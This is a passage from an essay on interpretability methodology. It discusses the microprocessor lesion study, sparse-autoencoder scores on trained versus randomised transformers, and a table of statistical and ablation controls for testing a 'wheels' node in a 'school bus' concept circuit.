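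Tuning curves also misled. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness. They think the apparent tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

The methods did find some real structure. A joint analysis of all the transistors' activity recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording argue that none of the methods came close to explaining how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which electrical engineering students routinely learn.

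Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own study, including that a brain differs from a processor in many ways and that the simulation only started the games and never played them. They also concede that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. In work on concept circuits, localizers and matched inputs are meant to isolate one operation in this way. The study is therefore a stronger warning about ablating units on a broad task, such as recognising a school bus, than about using a well-matched contrast.

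*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a method is tested more convincingly by finding a mechanism nobody had thought of, and confirming it with further experiments, than by recovering a known answer. Trained neural networks suit this test because nobody designed their internal workings. But the follow-up experiments may share the method's errors. For example, a "Donkey Kong transistor" found by ablation would seem to be confirmed by a second ablation on the same task. Small networks whose solution researchers can work out independently, such as Lepori and colleagues' arithmetic transformer, are a reasonable compromise.

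### Structure in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds convincing concepts in one must be detecting something the network didn't learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights.

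Heap and colleagues scored the features much as Meissen and colleagues scored labels. A language model described each feature, then judged whether highlighted words in new texts fitted the description. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores, but the gap was wider in small models. When they replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

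That last result suggests how an autoencoder can find an easily described "river" feature in a random network that has learned nothing about rivers. The network still receives the same list of numbers every time the word "river" occurs, and it turns similar inputs into similar activations. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A measure of this range distinguished the trained models from the random ones, although the description scores did not.

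Something similar may happen with images. Yellow patches have similar pixel values, so a probe could detect "yellow" in the early layers of a vision transformer even before training. If so, finding colours at the start of a concept circuit would be weak evidence of what the network has learned. Finding "school" or "stop sign" would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how random weights would produce them.

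In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a third version, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table compares these baselines' scores with those of normal autoencoders.

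| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small enough to cast doubt on the tests, although the baselines were not entirely random. In each baseline, the other parts of the autoencoder could still learn. The version with limited movement could also learn a good deal about directions. Its final directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in a layer of this size would almost always have a similarity close to zero.

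Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test how many an autoencoder would find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct a layer fairly well and still miss most of the rare concepts in it.

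This artificial case may be unusually hard. About 20 features were active at once in a layer of 100 units, while the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 active features for 2,304 units. Features interfere more when more of them are active per unit, so recovery rates in real networks could be higher, but nobody can measure them directly because the true features are unknown.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making randomised networks a routine control. As a demonstration, it reports a trained probe that predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than chance accuracy from the activations of BERT, a language model, with random weights. To turn such a comparison into a statistical test, one runs the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks and calculates

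$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other controls randomise only one block of the trained network, or rotate the activations of the layer under study so that single units lose any special role.

### Controls for a concept circuit

The table applies these checks to one node, "wheels", in a circuit for "school bus".

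| Possible failure | Control | Result that would support the node |
|---|---|---|
| A trained probe has memorised its labels | Give all pictures of the same object the same random label and retrain the probe | Accuracy is much lower than with real labels |
| "Wheels" is readable but unused | Raise and lower "wheels", and do the same to other features that are equally active | Only "wheels" shifts the label in the expected direction |
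| The feature looks selective by chance | Select it on half the pictures and measure it on the other half | It still responds more to wheels |
| The result depends on the ranking | Select features by activation, then again by attribution | Both rankings include "wheels" |
| The edit is too weak or too strong | Scale it to the length of the activations and choose its strength on separate pictures | The effect holds over a range of strengths |
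| Several features share the concept | Ablate all features that respond to wheels together | The damage exceeds that from an equally large group of other active features |
| The structure does not come from training | Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The feature is missing or has much less effect on later concepts |

Most of these controls take little extra computation. Splitting the pictures, shuffling the labels and changing the ranking can reuse saved activations, and the extra ablations are no slower than the original ones.

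Untrained networks are the exception for methods that use dictionaries, because each network needs its own. In the earlier illustration for ViT-B/16, training one set of dictionaries took the equivalent of 6.3 million forward passes, so 20 untrained networks would take 126 million. One untrained network is too few for a significance test but enough to reveal the kind of near-tie that Heap and colleagues found.
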